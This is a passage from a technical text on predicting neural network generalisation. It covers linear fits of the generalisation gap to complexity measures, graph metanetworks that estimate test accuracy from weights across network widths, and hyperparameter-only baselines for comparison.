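Unlabelled images from the new source would make choosing a network easier. One method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images above it equals the network's validation accuracy. The share of new images above that threshold is the predicted accuracy. Nakai and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, and say that a matched test is still missing. Because it uses more information than sharpness does, its results would belong in a separate column.

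### Predicting the size of the gap

Choosing a network requires only an ordering, but someone who has to decide whether a network is good enough to deploy needs a number. A sharpness of 210 is not a number of percentage points, so one first has to convert the measure. Dziugaite and colleagues tested how well this works with a straight line:

predicted gap = a × measure + b

They fitted one line to all 1,000 setups in their collection, from two-block networks trained on 6,250 images to six-block networks trained on 50,000. They required the slope a to be zero or more, since a good measure should rise with the gap. They computed each setup's mean squared prediction error over the ten seeds, then chose a and b to minimise the largest of these 1,000 errors. The baseline ignores the measure, so it predicts the same gap for every network.

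Suppose three setups have gaps of 8, 12 and 20 points, and the measure's values for them are 1, 2 and 3. The best constant prediction is 14, which is wrong by 6 points for the setups with the smallest and largest gaps. The best line is 6 × measure + 1, which predicts 7, 13 and 19 and is wrong by 1 point each time. Using the measure therefore reduces the worst error from 6 points to 1.

Many of the 24 measures beat the constant, so they contain information about the size of the gap that holds across all the setups. The PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness and the measures based on the path norm were among the best. The average error was very similar for all measures, but the worst-case error differed more. The ordering of the measures stayed much the same when Dziugaite and colleagues pooled the setups into larger groups.

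This result is more encouraging than the robust sign-error, on which every measure scored 1, but predicting a constant is a weak baseline. As in the ranking test, some of the success may come from dividing every measure by the number of training examples. A line fitted to training-set size alone would probably beat the constant too, and comparing each measure with that line would show how much the rest of the measure adds.

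Unlike ranking, numerical prediction depends on the scale of the measure. Dziugaite and colleagues replaced some measures with their logarithms to avoid numerical problems. A straight line fits a measure and its logarithm differently, so a measure could predict error badly just because it was on the wrong scale. Fitting an increasing curve of any shape instead of a line would remove this problem.

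They also fitted the line to the same networks on which they scored it. Fitting two numbers to 1,000 setups can't have inflated the results much. But anyone who wants to predict the error of a new network must first fit a and b to a collection of networks with known gaps, preferably on the same kind of data.

### Learning the measure from trained networks

If one needs a collection of networks with known errors anyway, one can use it to train a second network that estimates a trained network's test accuracy from its weights, without running that network on any images. This predictor uses no test labels for the network it is assessing, but it has learned from the test results of many others.

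In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) studied whether a predictor trained on narrow networks also works for wide ones. This would be useful because narrow networks take much less computation to train. Their predictor treats a network as a graph, with a node for each unit and a link for each weight. In every round, each node combines the numbers held by its neighbours with the weights on the links. After several rounds, the predictor merges the results from all nodes into one estimate. It applies the same rules to every node, so it accepts networks of any width.

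Accepting a wider network doesn't mean judging it correctly. Suppose a hidden unit sends its output onward with a weight of 3. One can replace it with two identical units that each send their output onward with a weight of 1.5, and the network still gives the same answer to every input. An ordinary predictor that adds up messages can give the two networks different estimates. Ma and colleagues fix this in three ways:

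- They multiply each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, so 1 × 3 and 2 × 1.5 become the same.
- They average the messages instead of adding them.
- They average over the units in each hidden layer at the end.

Another version uses the weights only in matrix multiplications, as the network does, so small changes to the weights that barely affect the network's output also barely affect the estimate.

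They tested the predictors on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and scored them by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' summed squared errors to the summed squared distances of the true accuracies from their average. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. For true accuracies of 90%, 86%, 85% and 80%, the squared distances from the average add up to 50.75, so if every prediction is off by 1 point, R² is 1 − 4 ÷ 50.75 = 0.92.

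Both sets of changes improved the predictions for wider networks. Predictions also transferred much better when the starting weights and learning rates changed with width under maximal-update parameterisation, a scheme that keeps training similar at all widths. With this scheme and the matrix version, the scores barely changed as width increased, and across all the tasks in the study performance held at up to 42 times the width used for learning. Ma and colleagues varied only the width, so it is unknown whether such a predictor, trained on shallow networks, would work on deep ones.

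### Hyperparameters as a rival

Ma and colleagues point out that a network's weights reflect how it was trained. Strong weight decay, for example, leaves smaller weights. A predictor could therefore learn to recognise the training recipe and predict its usual accuracy, without learning anything else about what makes a network generalise.

To test how much a weight-based predictor adds beyond the hyperparameters, one can fit a simple baseline, such as a decision tree, that predicts test accuracy from only the learning rate, batch size, dropout and so on. Both predictors should be fitted to the same networks and compared on the same new ones. If the baseline reaches an R² of 0.80 and the weight-based predictor reaches 0.85, the weights explain a quarter of the variance that the hyperparameters leave unexplained, which is a much more modest success than 0.85 suggests.

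A table of results from narrow networks should be an especially strong baseline when wide networks follow maximal-update parameterisation, because the best hyperparameters then stay nearly the same across widths. A learning rate that worked best for narrow networks will probably work well for wide ones, so the table would already rank the wide networks quite well. If a predictor scores equally well across widths, that is therefore weak evidence that it has learned more than which hyperparameters work well.

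Any test of a hand-made measure should include the same baseline. The point score built from rules of thumb in the section on ranking reached a higher Ψ than every measure in the 2019 study. Using it to select a network amounts to choosing the setup whose settings usually generalise best. Parameter count is a very limited selector of this kind. Its regret in the 2026 benchmark was 0.351, only slightly below that of a random choice, partly because in 18 of the 26 candidate sets all networks had the same architecture and so the same parameter count.

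A predictor that uses only hyperparameters can't distinguish networks that differ only in their seed, but the differences in test error between such networks are mostly luck. A more useful way to compare a measure with this predictor is to hold out all the networks trained with certain values of a hyperparameter. The predictor then has to extrapolate, and a measure that captures something real about the trained network should predict test error more accurately.
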